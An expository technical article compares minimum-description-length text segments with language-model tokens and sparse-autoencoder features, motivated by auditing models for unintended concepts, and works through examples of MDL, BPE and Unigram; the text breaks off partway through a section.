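# Do the learned features of language models match compression-optimal units of text?

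## What is being compared: text segments, tokens and learned features

Minimum description length (MDL) segmentation cuts text into reusable pieces. It searches for the lexicon that minimizes the total number of bits needed to encode both the lexicon and the text written with it. A tokenizer splits a language model's input into fixed strings called tokens, and researchers have extracted many features, internal patterns that become active on particular kinds of input, from inside the models. MDL segmentation was developed in the 1990s, long before these models, by people studying how children and computers might learn words. Whether language models use the pieces it selects is an empirical question. The answer matters mostly to people who inspect models for hidden behaviour, since they have few outside standards for what a list of a model's features should contain.

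A grammarian would divide "unhelpfulness" into four morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word: un, help, ful and ness. MDL segmentation often makes similar cuts without being given any grammar. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Morphemes*, Creutz and Lagus ran such a program on 100,000 words of English, mainly newspaper text, and it divided "affectionate" into affect + ion + ate and "affectingly" into affect + ing + ly. It is reasonable to guess that MDL segmentation would divide "unhelpfulness" into un + help + ful + ness, but the result would depend on how often the word and its parts appear in the corpus. In the paper's Finnish results, very common words stayed whole and rare words were often broken into too many pieces.

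Tokens may divide the word differently. Token lists on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, show that the vocabulary of GPT-2 small includes both "ness" and "fulness" as single strings. The tokenizer of this model, which is old and has 124 million parameters but remains a standard test subject, could therefore split "unhelpfulness" into un + help + fulness, with two suffixes fused. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives a worse example from Llama-2-7b, whose tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n, ort, he and astern, losing both "north" and "east".

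A feature is a response to a word, not a piece of it. Neuronpedia lists a GPT-2 small feature with the label "words related to qualities or characteristics ending in 'ness'", active on 0.017 per cent of tokens. Another feature has a label for occurrences of the word "helpful", and one deeper in the model has a label for words related to help or assistance in general. Some or all of these features might become active on "unhelpfulness", depending partly on where the token boundaries fall. The labels are hypotheses that a different language model wrote after seeing examples of where each feature was active.

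### The two-part code

Description length has an exact meaning. Imagine a sender who first transmits a model M and then transmits data D in a code that relies on that model. The total cost in bits is

L(M, D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

This is a two-part code, and the MDL principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, selects the model with the smallest total. For text, M is the lexicon, and the second term is the number of bits needed to write the text as a sequence of lexicon entries. A larger lexicon takes more bits to send but shortens the encoded text. At five bits a letter, the rate Creutz and Lagus used, an entry for "ness" takes 20 bits once, and a reference to it can then replace those letters in every word with that ending. An entry for "unhelpfulness" takes 65 bits, and is unlikely to save that many in a corpus that contains the word only twice.

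Each reference to an entry also takes bits, and only a few entries can have short codewords. If the codeword 0 stands for one segment, no other codeword may begin with 0, or the receiver could not tell where one ends and the next begins. The Kraft inequality states that the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all items x cannot exceed 1, where L(x) is the length of the codeword for x. Within this limit, the average codeword is shortest when an item of probability p has a codeword of −log₂ p bits. A segment that accounts for one in eight of the segments in a text then takes 3 bits, and one that accounts for one in 1,024 takes 10. Any set of probabilities defines a code in this way, and any efficient code implies a set of probabilities, so predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well.

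Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, works through a toy table with 24 filled cells. Lexicon and data together take 92.5 bits when the lexicon has one entry for each single item, and 63.3 bits when it has entries for items that often occur together, so the second lexicon is the better model. Galbrun stresses that compression is a tool for comparing models here. No message is actually sent, so only the lengths matter, and they can include fractions of a bit. L(M), the length of the lexicon's description, is open to manipulation because whoever designs the code can give some patterns shorter descriptions than others. Galbrun mentions the accusation of "putting your fingers on the scale". A compression-optimal unit is therefore optimal only for a stated corpus and a stated type of code.

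### Tokens, activations and sparse autoencoders

A standard transformer language model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The vector passes through a series of layers, twelve in that model, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and its value at one token position and layer an activation. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, carries information forward from earlier positions, so the activation at the last token of a word can represent the whole word. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token.

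The separate numbers inside a model seldom mean anything on their own. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

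fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here W is the matrix of encoder weights, b and c are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector dᵢ, of length one, is the direction of feature i. Training minimises, over a very large sample of activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty, and its encoder keeps only the K largest strengths.

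L0 is the average number of features that are active (have a strength above zero) at once. The best-known dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Joseph Bloom's, have 24,576 features at each of the twelve layers, about 32 times the length of the activation, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). At layer 8 the L0 is 65, so the SAE rebuilds each activation from 65 of its 24,576 features on average.

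### Two description lengths

An SAE also gives rise to a two-part code, but for a model's activations rather than for text. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes a sender who transmits the decoder once and then the feature strengths for each activation. The receiver uses these to rebuild each activation to within a set tolerance. The activation description length is the total number of bits sent. The text description length is the number of bits needed for a lexicon of segments and a text written with it.

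The description lengths of the text and of the activations can change independently. If developers retrain a model from a different random start, its activations change, and their description length generally changes too, while the text and its MDL segments stay the same. Deleting an entry from the lexicon changes the text's description length but not the activations. The text can also be recovered exactly from its code, whereas the activations can be recovered only approximately. Galbrun admits only lossless codes when comparing models, since a lossy message may be shorter because the model captures more structure or because the copy is less accurate. Two SAEs can therefore be compared fairly only at the same reconstruction error. Token count, which tokenizer papers often call "compression", differs from both description lengths because it leaves out the size of the vocabulary and counts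 a rare token the same as a common one.

### Why the units might agree, and why they need not

There is reason to expect learned features to match compression-optimal units, because training a language model also trains it to compress text. Training minimises the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that this loss is precisely the number of bits needed to encode the token with the model's predictions. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) applied this equivalence by combining language models with an arithmetic coder, which converts predicted probabilities into a bit string of almost exactly that length. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size,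 compared with 32.3 per cent for gzip, an ordinary compression program.

Reusable parts in turn improve compression. *The Unsupervised Acquisition of a Lexicon from Continuous Speech* (de Marcken, 1995) describes an MDL program that analysed a standard corpus of American English and learned an entry for "the government of the united states". The program built that entry from smaller ones, such as "united states" and "government", and built "government" from "govern" and "ment". De Marcken wrote that the point of discovering words is that they improve compression, "or equivalently, prediction". If good prediction depends on such parts, a good predictor plausibly has some internal counterpart of them. An SAE seems like the right tool for finding it, because it rebuilds every activation from a few reusable directions.

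This argument has gaps. Next-token training minimises the code length of the data given the model, but doesn't count the length of the model itself. When Delétang and colleagues included the parameters at two bytes each, Llama 2's result went from 8.9 per cent of the original file to 1,408.9 per cent. An entry belongs in an MDL lexicon only if it shortens the encoded data by more than its own length, but a unit stored in a network's weights doesn't have to meet that condition. One can answer that this depends on how description length is counted. Under prequential coding, which Donoway and colleagues use, sender and receiver train identical copies of the model as the data arrive, so the sender doesn't transmit the parameters and the total length is the sum of the losses during training. A very large network can then provide a short description of the data. But the message contains no lexicon,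 and its length doesn't identify a particular list of units.

Developers also fix the tokenizer's vocabulary before training begins, and the model predicts tokens from it, not letters. If "fulness" is one token, the input contains no boundary between "ful" and "ness". The model can still learn that "fulness" behaves like "ness", and the "ness" feature of GPT-2 small favours output tokens including "fulness", "liness", "ity" and "itude". Delétang and colleagues describe tokenization as a pre-compression. They found that it does not in general improve the final compression rate, and they attribute its popularity to fitting more text into the model's limited context.

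The SAE's objective has no term for text. It rewards accurate reconstruction of activation vectors and few active features. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) explains that typical designs score the activation at each token position separately and with equal weight. The objective does not minimise the description length of activations either. Bricken and colleagues first looked for the dictionary that gave the least total information in the autoencoder and data combined, which is in effect an MDL criterion. They gave it up because it did not generally track how interpretable or how sparse the features were. Dictionaries with hundreds of features active at once could score better than much sparser ones.

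A feature dictionary also depends on how the SAE was trained, not only on the model it describes. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted features that respond to one vocabulary item and its variants, and found them 46 times as common in one family of SAEs as in another on models of similar size. The models differed as well as the SAEs, so that ratio alone is weak evidence for an effect of SAE training. Their comparisons on the same base model are stronger evidence. Deleting such a feature could severely impair the prediction of its token under one SAE family, while under another the model recovered almost immediately.

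### The three comparisons

We therefore need to compare three kinds of language model units with the same compression-optimal (MDL) segments: tokens, the word units the model builds internally, and SAE features.

Tokens and segments are the most direct comparison, since both are strings that cover the same text and their boundaries can be compared without running a model. This comparison tests the tokenizer, and most tokenizers either merge frequent neighbours or prune a long list of candidates, without minimising a full two-part code.

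The model's internal word units are harder to observe. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of detokenization, in which the model combines a word's tokens into one representation at the last token, mostly in the early and middle layers. This still happened when words contained typos or were split arbitrarily, such as "cats" into "ca" + "ts". So a model may have a unit for "northeastern" even if its tokenizer splits the word badly. Internal units may also be longer than words. Feucht and colleagues note that no one could infer the meaning of "Neil Young" or "break a leg" from the separate tokens. An MDL lexicon also contains phrases, so the right counterpart for an internal unit may be a long segment rather than a morpheme.

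Features are harder to compare than segments or tokens because a feature is not itself a string of text. The "ness" feature nearly matches a string, but it is found at the input to GPT-2's first layer, where the activation contains only the token's own vector and its position, so it could hardly respond to anything except tokens. Two layers later, Neuronpedia shows a feature that is active on 1.6 per cent of tokens and has three automatic labels, one for words ending in "-ness" or "-ation", one for words about mental and emotional states, and one for abstract concepts and social issues. Matching this feature to a segment requires first deciding which label is right. Some features may not correspond to any string. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that a minority of the features at layer 8 of GPT-2 respond to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens.

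Tokens can match the MDL segments even if the learned features do not, and vice versa. A tokenizer might reproduce the segments perfectly while the SAE learns features for topics and moods, and a model trained on arbitrary fragments might still combine them into whole words.

### What an auditor wants from a dictionary

Auditors examine a trained model to find out whether it has learned something its developers did not intend or did not disclose, such as a bias against some group. If they already know what they are looking for, SAEs may not be the best tool. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review an evaluation on 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. They argue that SAEs are instead good at listing concepts that nobody thought to specify in advance, which is often what auditors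 need to do.

Such a list has to be complete. If the model uses a concept that the dictionary has no feature for, an auditor who searches for it will find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. The list also has to be readable, meaning that a person can tell what each feature stands for without studying it in combination with the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the property that makes this possible independent additivity. Without it, a person might have to study combinations of features, and 24,576 features form about 302 million pairs. A dictionary that rebuilds every activation almost perfectly with hundreds of features active at a time leaves little out, but it is too hard to read to be of much use.

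An auditor could use MDL segments as a checklist compiled without looking at the model. If a dictionary has no feature for "un-", for example, how much that gap should worry the auditor depends on whether the model uses such a unit.

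## How to compute the segments with the shortest description

To compile such a checklist, an auditor chooses a corpus and a code, decides whether to count every occurrence of a word or each distinct word once, and searches for the lexicon with the smallest total length. The auditor then repeats the search under slightly different conditions to see which segments reappear. Each of these choices can change the result, as a corpus of only eight different words can show.

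### The cost of a lexicon and a text

Many MDL segmenters use some version of the cost function in Morfessor, a family of programs that began with the one by Creutz and Lagus. Ali, Ochieng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Core Tokenizer*, write it in two parts:

lexicon bits = b × Σ (|m| + 1)

corpus bits = C log₂ C − Σ c(m) log₂ c(m)

Both sums run over the segments m in the lexicon. b is the number of bits per character, |m| is the segment's length in characters, c(m) is the number of times it occurs in the segmented text, and C is the total of those counts. The +1, which Creutz and Lagus left out, is for an end marker, which the receiver needs to tell where each entry ends.

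The second formula follows from the rule that an item of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Segment m makes up c(m)/C of the text, so each occurrence takes log₂ C − log₂ c(m) bits, and summing over all C occurrences gives the corpus bits. This is a unigram code, meaning that the number of bits for a segment doesn't depend on the segments before it. The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the counts. De Marcken makes a similar omission and calls the missing amount negligible for large lexicons, though the omission slightly favours lexicons with many entries.

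### Eight words

Suppose a corpus contains only the words walk, walks, walked, walking, talk, talks, talked and talking, n times each. Each character takes 4 bits, and the receiver already has the word boundaries.

A lexicon of the eight whole words has 44 letters and eight end markers, which at 4 bits each take 4 × 52 = 208 bits. The text has 8n words, and each of the eight makes up one-eighth of them, so each occurrence takes 3 bits. The total is 208 + 24n bits.

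The lexicon walk, talk, s, ed, ing has only 14 letters and five end markers, which take 4 × 19 = 76 bits. But six of the eight words now need two segments, so the text has 14n segments instead of 8n. The two stems occur 4n times each and the three endings 2n times each, which gives

14n log₂ 14n − 2 × 4n log₂ 4n − 3 × 2n log₂ 2n ≈ 31.3n

With splitting, the total is 76 + 31.3n bits. At n = 10 that is 389 bits, compared with 448 for whole words, so splitting gives a shorter description. But each increase of one in n adds 7.3 more bits to the split text than to the unsplit text, so above about n = 18 the extra text outweighs the 132 bits saved on the lexicon and splitting gives the longer description.

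The unigram code wastes bits because it lets any segment follow any other. It reserves a codeword for "ing" even at the start of a word, where "ing" never appears. A code with a simple grammar avoids this by encoding a stem and then an ending. The stem takes 1 bit because there are two, and the ending takes 2 bits because there are four (s, ed, ing or none). Every word therefore takes 3 bits, the same as in the whole-word code. The lexicon needs one more end marker for the empty ending, so the total is 80 + 24n bits, and splitting gives a shorter description than whole words at every n.

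| Lexicon and code | Total bits | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters, unigram code | 88 + 140.2n | 228 | 1,490 | 7,099 |
| Whole words, unigram code | 208 + 24n | 232 | 448 | 1,408 |
| Stems and endings, unigram code | 76 + 31.3n | 107 | 389 | 1,641 |
| Stems and endings, stem-then-ending code | 80 + 24n | 104 | 320 | 1,280 |

The code in the last row is clearly the shortest because all eight combinations are equally common. In real text, some endings are more common with some stems, so a code that picks the ending regardless of the stem uses more bits per word than a whole-word code. The extra bits per word equal the mutual information between stem and ending, the number of bits that one gives about the other. Even at 0.05 bits per word, the extra bits would cancel the 128 bits saved on the lexicon after 2,560 words. A richer code moves the point at which the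 whole-word code becomes shorter, often by a lot, but doesn't usually eliminate it.

### What the optimum depends on

So the compression-optimal segmentation of "walking" depends on the corpus, the way of counting and the code.

Repeating a text doubles its corpus bits without changing its lexicon bits, so more long entries become worthwhile as the corpus grows. This complicates a comparison with language models, whose training corpora are enormous. With a unigram code and every occurrence counted, an MDL lexicon for such a corpus would probably consist largely of whole words and phrases, and a list of morphemes would require another method.

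One way is to count each distinct word once, which amounts to setting n = 1. Splitting then gives a much shorter description, 107 bits instead of 232. In *Team Ryu's Submission to SIGMORPHON 2024 Shared Task on Subword Tokenization* (2024), the team trained one Morfessor model on 53,000 distinct words and ignored how often they occurred. For another, it used the logarithm of each word's frequency so that a few very common words wouldn't dominate. Counting distinct words suits compressing a dictionary, while counting occurrences suits compressing running text, which is closer to what a language model learns to predict.

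Another way is to weight the two parts of the description length. *Transfer learning and subword sampling for asymmetric-resource one-to-many neural translation* (2020) explains the usual method, which multiplies the corpus bits by a number α. Raising α reduces splitting. In the eight-word example, the weight has the same effect as replacing n with αn, so a corpus with n = 100 and α = 0.1 has the same best lexicon as an unweighted one with n = 10. The weight is useful when you already know how finely the words should be cut. But the weighted sum is no longer the length of any message, and a researcher who tunes α until the segments look like morphemes can't cite them as evidence that compression finds morphemes.

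Smaller details of the code also move the break-even point. In the example, it falls from about 18 to about 16 without the end markers, and rises to about 22 at 5 bits a character instead of 4. *DUET* (2026), a segmenter for low-resource languages, makes the dependence on the code explicit. It has two MDL objectives, one that uses paradigms (sets of related forms such as walk, walks and walked) and one that ignores them, and a rule for choosing between their answers when both are active.

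### How three programs search

Given a cost function, a program has to find a lexicon that makes it small. De Marcken, Brent, and Creutz and Lagus did this in quite different ways.

De Marcken's program builds entries from smaller ones. Its entry for "clearly", with the space before it, refers to the entries for "clear" and "ly" and takes about 21 bits, compared with 40 if it were spelled out at five bits a character. The program starts with single characters, then repeatedly estimates how probable each entry is, adds entries that should lower the total description length, estimates the probabilities again, and deletes entries whose removal should lower the total. It considers adding sequences of two or three existing entries that occur together more often than expected by chance. Deletion matters because a long entry can make the shorter ones that led to it redundant.

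De Marcken ran this on 90 per cent of the Brown corpus, about a million words of American English. After fifteen rounds, the lexicon had 30,347 entries, and the text and lexicon together took 2.12 bits per character, compared with 2.95 for gzip. The lexicon and other overhead made up only 9.5 per cent of the total.

Brent wanted a model of how a child might learn words from speech, so the program had to deal with each utterance before hearing the next. Brent (1999), in *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery*, starts from a probability model instead of a code, which comes to much the same thing, since the most probable segmentation is also the one with the shortest ideal code. The model imagines that someone picks a number of distinct words, picks a string of phonemes for each, picks how often each will occur, puts all the occurrences in some order,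 and then removes the boundaries. If the k-th word of the text is a familiar one that has now occurred f times, adding it multiplies the probability of the whole text by

(f / k) × ((f − 1) / f)²

The first factor is roughly the word's relative frequency. The second is one-quarter for a word that has occurred only once before, and it approaches 1 as the word becomes common. A different factor applies to new words. It shrinks rapidly with the word's length, so a long new word adds a lot to the description length.

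Brent tested the program, MBDP-1, on transcripts of nine mothers talking to children of about 18 months, a total of 9,790 utterances with 33,387 words. It did better on every measure than five other learning methods, including one based on the probability of each phoneme given the previous one and one based on a small neural network. Another of the five, Olivier's algorithm from 1968, also chooses the most probable sequence of words, but it has no penalty for adding long words to the lexicon, and its words grew far too long. *Incremental Learning for Fully Unsupervised Word Segmentation* (Chen, 2014) reports the same problem on Brent's corpus. With no penalty on word length, Chen's program found only 12.2 per cent of the true boundaries, although 95.6 per cent of the boundaries it placed were right.

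Creutz and Lagus segmented individual words, particularly with Finnish in mind, where a word may contain many stems and endings. Their program reads a word and compares leaving it whole with every way of cutting it in two. It keeps the option that gives the shortest description and, if that is a cut, does the same to each half. When a word recurs, the program discards the old segmentation and segments the word again. At intervals it stops reading to re-segment earlier words in random order, which Creutz and Lagus call "dreaming". Words from the start of the corpus need this most, because the program cut them before it had found good segments. The average description length per word dropped suddenly with each round of dreaming.

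On Finnish, the program ended with 6,302 segments and 2.09 million bits in total. Linguistica, an MDL program by Goldsmith that looks for stems and suffixes, ended with 22,075 segments and 2.88 million bits. Creutz and Lagus point out that the comparison favours their method because they measured both programs with their own cost function.

### Why the search is hard

If the lexicon and its probabilities are already fixed, finding the shortest encoding of a text is easy. A program can work from left to right and keep only the shortest encoding of the text up to each position. Choosing the lexicon is hard, because how much an entry shortens the description depends on the other entries. Trying every segmentation is infeasible. Brent's corpus has 95,809 phonemes, with a possible boundary between any two neighbours in an utterance, which gives 2 to the power of 86,019 possible segmentations.

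Several hardness proofs bear indirectly on this problem. Kastreva, Whittington and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenisation over Bounded Alphabets Is Hard*, study how to choose a fixed number of strings so that a text splits into as few tokens as possible. They prove that deciding whether a given token count is achievable is NP-complete, even for texts with only two different characters. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best count in every case. Bastan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization*, prove a much stronger result. For a corpus of length n, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a token count within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best, for any fixed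 ε between 0 and 1. Earlier work had ruled out only factors below 1.000002.

Both proofs are about token count with a limit on the number of entries. The description length of a text is measured in bits and includes the bits needed for each entry, with no fixed limit on how many there are. Bastan and colleagues also study a variant that is somewhat closer to MDL. It still counts tokens instead of bits, but it sets a limit B on the combined length of the entries instead of their number. They give an algorithm for this variant but don't prove that it is hard. The algorithm can exceed both the limit and the best token count by a factor that grows in proportion to log n × log B.

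So these papers don't prove that finding the shortest two-part code is intractable, although it would be surprising if it were easy. They also concern the worst case, and their proofs use artificial strings designed to be difficult. Ordinary English may be much easier. None of the three programs is guaranteed to find the best lexicon, so it is safer to call the result the shortest description found than the shortest description.

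The eight-word example shows how a program that changes one word at a time can get stuck. With n = 10, starting from whole words gives a total of 448 bits. Cutting "walked" into walk + ed removes four letters from the lexicon and saves 16 bits, but it adds about 25 bits to the text, so the total rises to 457. Cutting "walks", "walking" or any of the three forms of "talk" on its own also raises the total, so the program stops at 448 bits and never reaches the lexicon that brings the total down to 389. Cutting "walked" and "talked" together would lower the total to 436, because the two words share the entry "ed".

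Two programs with the same cost function and corpus can also end up with different segments because they process the words in different ways. Up to n = 6, a single cut does shorten the description. A program that reads the text word by word, as Creutz and Lagus's does, processes these words while their counts are still low, so it may find the endings early and keep them. A program that starts with the full counts may not find them.

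### How to check stability

It is important to run the search more than once, because it can stop before finding the shortest description. An auditor can shuffle the corpus, start from letters in one run and whole words in another, use only half the text, or slightly change the bits per character. Segments that appear in nearly every run are safe to put on a checklist of features to look for in a model's dictionary. If the dictionary has no feature for one of the other segments, the reason may be only that the search chose the wrong segment.

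A study should report the total description length along with the segments, because very different lexicons can have almost the same total. At n = 18 in the example, a lexicon of eight words and one of five stems and endings differ by only half a bit out of 640. The same thing happens in real text. When de Marcken slightly changed the conditions for creating entries, the lexicon grew by about 40 per cent, from 30,347 entries to 42,668, while the total rose by only 3 per cent, from 2.12 to 2.19 bits per character. Yet the larger lexicon predicted unseen text better, at 1.97 bits per character against 2.04, so the lexicon with the shortest description doesn't necessarily contain the units a good predictor would use.

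Chen combines near-tied segmentations by vote. The program has two adjustable penalties on word length, so Chen tried 2,601 combinations, ranked the outputs by description length, and took a vote among the ten best on every possible boundary. The vote improved accuracy only slightly, but an auditor could also use the size of the majority to judge how far to trust each boundary.

### Failures to look for

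Some errors are common enough that it is worth looking for them before comparing the segments with anything.

A program that treats spaces as ordinary characters stores frequent phrases as single entries. This is often reasonable, as with "united states". But de Marcken's program also learned "ed by the", which begins in the middle of one word and ends two words later, and used it about 106 times. The string is common because passive verbs in English are often followed by "by the". The program could not represent categories such as verb or noun, so it could record the pattern only by storing the letters.

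A phrase needs very little repetition to get its own entry. "Norman Vincent Peale" occurs twice and takes about 60 bits to spell from smaller entries. Spelling it out both times would take about 120 bits, while creating an entry and referring to it twice, at 19 bits each, takes about 98. De Marcken calls many of these rare entries uninteresting coincidences, useful only because of the peculiarities of the corpus. In the Brown corpus, "radiopasteurization" and "scratching her nose" both occur six times and are both 19 characters long, so frequency and length don't show that only the first is a word.

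Rare words have the opposite problem, because the program builds them from whatever segments are already in its lexicon. In a passage that de Marcken's program hadn't seen, it cut the surname Colquitt into col + qui + tt and Callan into call + an. The second is worse for an auditor, because "call" is a real word that has nothing to do with the name. Creutz and Lagus's program cut the Finnish word "eläintarhan" ("of the zoo") into eläin + tar + han, but the correct parts are eläin, tarha and n.

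The last group of failures occurs because a segment is an unbroken string, and not all morphology works by joining strings together. In Arabic, the consonants k-t-b carry the idea of writing, and the vowels between them change from form to form, so no unbroken string contains just the root. De Marcken mentions this non-concatenative morphology in Semitic languages as something a simple lexicon can't explain, and English has a little of it in "sing", "sang" and "sung". Spelling changes cause a milder version of the problem: "easily" contains "easi", not "easy", and "hoped" could be "hope" + "d" or "hop" + "ed". A single segment can also have two functions. The English "s" marks both plural nouns and third-person verbs, but an MDL lexicon has one entry for both.

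More searching won't fix these last cases, since they would remain even in the best possible lexicon of strings. If a language model has a past-tense feature that is active on both "walked" and "sang", no segment will match it, and the mismatch is due to the segments.

### Do the segments match morphemes, or the words children learn?

The segments with the shortest description match morphemes moderately well. Creutz and Lagus inspected the segmentation of 1,000 different Finnish words by hand. Weighting each word by its frequency, they judged that 49.6 per cent were cut correctly and completely, 29.7 per cent had no wrong boundaries but lacked some right ones, and 20.6 per cent had at least one wrong boundary. Linguistica got 43.1 per cent right.

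Creutz and Lagus also measured how predictably the segments lined up with the grammatical labels from an existing parser. In Finnish, methods with shorter descriptions did better. This was not always true in English, where a third method, which ignored the lexicon's description length, reached a shorter total than Linguistica (1.34 million bits against 1.44 million) but lined up much worse with the labels. The MDL program had the shortest total in English and lined up best, though only slightly better than Linguistica. Creutz and Lagus can't tell whether their program did well because of its cost function or its way of splitting words.

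The scores for whole words are higher but easier to misread. After de Marcken removed the spaces from 34,438 sentences of mothers' speech, 96.2 per cent of the true words matched an entry at some level of the program's analysis, and entries cut across only 0.9 per cent of them. But a word counts as found if it appears at any level, from letters up to phrases, and a method that proposes so many units will naturally miss very few words. Brent points out that in de Marcken's later results on the Brown corpus, only about one in six of the units in the hierarchy was a true word.

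Chen's scores are stricter, because each text gets a single segmentation and a word counts only if both of its boundaries are right. They are F-scores, which combine the share of proposed words that are correct with the share of true words found. On the mothers' speech from Brent's study, the segmentation with the shortest description scored 83.7 out of 100, and on four collections of Chinese text Chen's method scored between 80.0 and 80.9. The 83.7 came from a bigram code, in which the code length of a word depends on the word before it. When Chen used a unigram code to select the segmentation instead, the score was 64.1. A unigram code tends to join words that often occur together, because it has no other way to use that pattern to shorten the description. Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2009), in *A Bayesian framework for word segmentation*, had already used models with context to keep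 common word pairs from being treated as single words.

Chen also tested whether shorter descriptions generally mean better segmentations. Across all the finished and half-finished outputs they did, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between description length and F-score under the bigram code. Among finished segmentations alone, which are the ones a user would choose between, the correlation was −0.78, and with a trigram code it was only −0.46. Description length is useful for ruling out bad segmentations but less useful for ranking decent ones. Chen notes that Magistry and Sagot found cases in Chinese where MDL failed to improve on their starting point.

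The link to children is more tentative. Some of the errors Brent's program made look like ones a learner might make. For example, it split "nose" into no + se, presumably because "no" is a common word and the final sound is a common ending. Brent's model also predicts that a listener will take an utterance with no familiar part as one new word, and will tend to pick out familiar words and treat what is left as new. Dahan and Brent found evidence for this in experiments with an artificial language, but their subjects were adults. Children also have information that none of these programs had, such as what the speaker is pointing at. De Marcken called it "plainly absurd" to assume that children learn the sounds of words independently of their meanings.

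## How closely tokenizers match those segments

A tokenizer's vocabulary is also a list of reusable strings chosen from a corpus. The usual training methods don't count the bits needed to store the list, so they can't determine how long it should be, and developers fix its length in advance. Tokens can also differ from MDL segments because the training method minimises a different quantity or searches in a different order. Most recent studies compare tokens with morphemes. MDL segments match morphemes only moderately well, so these studies give indirect evidence of how closely tokens match MDL segments.

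### How BPE builds a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters or bytes as its tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the corpus, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever the pair occurs, and counts again. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and training ends when the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies these merges in the same order.

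This is what BPE does to the corpus of eight words, from "walk" to "talking", in which each word occurs n times:

| Merge | New token | Occurrences | Tokens left in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | single letters | | 44n |
| 1 | al | 8n | 36n |
| 2 | alk | 8n | 28n |
| 3 | walk | 4n | 24n |
| 4 | talk | 4n | 20n |
| 5 | ed | 2n | 18n |
| 6 | in | 2n | 16n |
| 7 | ing | 2n | 14n |
| 8 to 13 | the six inflected forms | n each | 8n |

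Some pairs tie, so a different choice at the first merge would produce "lk" instead of "al". Either way, after seven merges the text consists of walk, talk, s, ed and ing, the stems and endings that give the shorter description when n is small. Six more merges turn each inflected form into a single token.

Nothing in the BPE algorithm makes it stop after seven merges. Repeating the corpus n times multiplies every pair count by n, so the merges come in the same order whatever n is. With a budget of seven merges, BPE produces stems and endings even at n = 1,000, where whole words would give a much shorter description. Raising the budget to thirteen produces whole words, even at n = 1, where they make the description much longer.

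The tokens "al", "alk" and "in" stay in the vocabulary even though they no longer occur in the text as separate tokens. Large tokenizers have such leftovers too. In *Objective vs. Search*, Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026) trained BPE on English with a vocabulary of about 128,000 and found that 34,224 tokens later became parts of longer ones. Of these, 3.5 per cent never occurred on their own in the test text. A segmenter with Morfessor's cost function would delete such entries, because they take bits to store and save none.

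### How Unigram prunes one

The Unigram tokenizer starts with a large set of candidates, typically about a million substrings of the corpus, and deletes them in rounds until the list is short enough. In each round, it estimates a probability for every candidate by weighing all the ways the candidates could make up the text. It then estimates how many more bits the text would take to encode without each candidate, and deletes those whose removal would add the fewest. It always keeps single characters so that it can encode any text.

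For a token s with n(s) expected occurrences, Yavuz and colleagues write the estimate as

deletion cost ≈ n(s) × [log₂ p(s) − log₂ p(r)]

Here r is the most probable way to spell s with the remaining tokens, and p(r) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in r. Suppose "walked" has a probability of 1/1,024, "walk" 1/64 and "ed" 1/128. "Walked" takes 10 bits as a single token and 6 + 7 = 13 bits as "walk" and "ed", so deleting the "walked" token adds 3 bits for each occurrence.

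An MDL program would compare the bits that deleting a word adds to the text with the bits it saves in the lexicon. At 4 bits a character, with an end marker, the entry for "walked" takes 28 bits. If the word occurs nine times, deleting the entry adds 27 bits to the text, so an MDL program would delete it. Unigram keeps it if the vocabulary budget has room. Unigram can rank entries by how many bits deleting them would add to the text, but this ranking can't show whether an entry takes more bits in the lexicon than it saves in the text.

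Unigram splits new text into the most probable sequence of tokens, which isn't always the one with the fewest tokens. It may split a common plural into a stem and "s" even when the vocabulary contains the whole word, if the product of the two pieces' probabilities is higher than the whole word's probability.

### Token count, likelihood and description length

BPE reduces the token count by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens. Merging a pair that occurs c times removes c tokens, so the most frequent pair gives the largest immediate reduction. Unigram is trained to maximize the text's likelihood under a unigram model, which is equivalent to minimizing the corpus bits in Morfessor's cost function. The full description length also includes the lexicon bits.

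The first two quantities have a simple relation:

unigram bits = number of tokens × average bits per token

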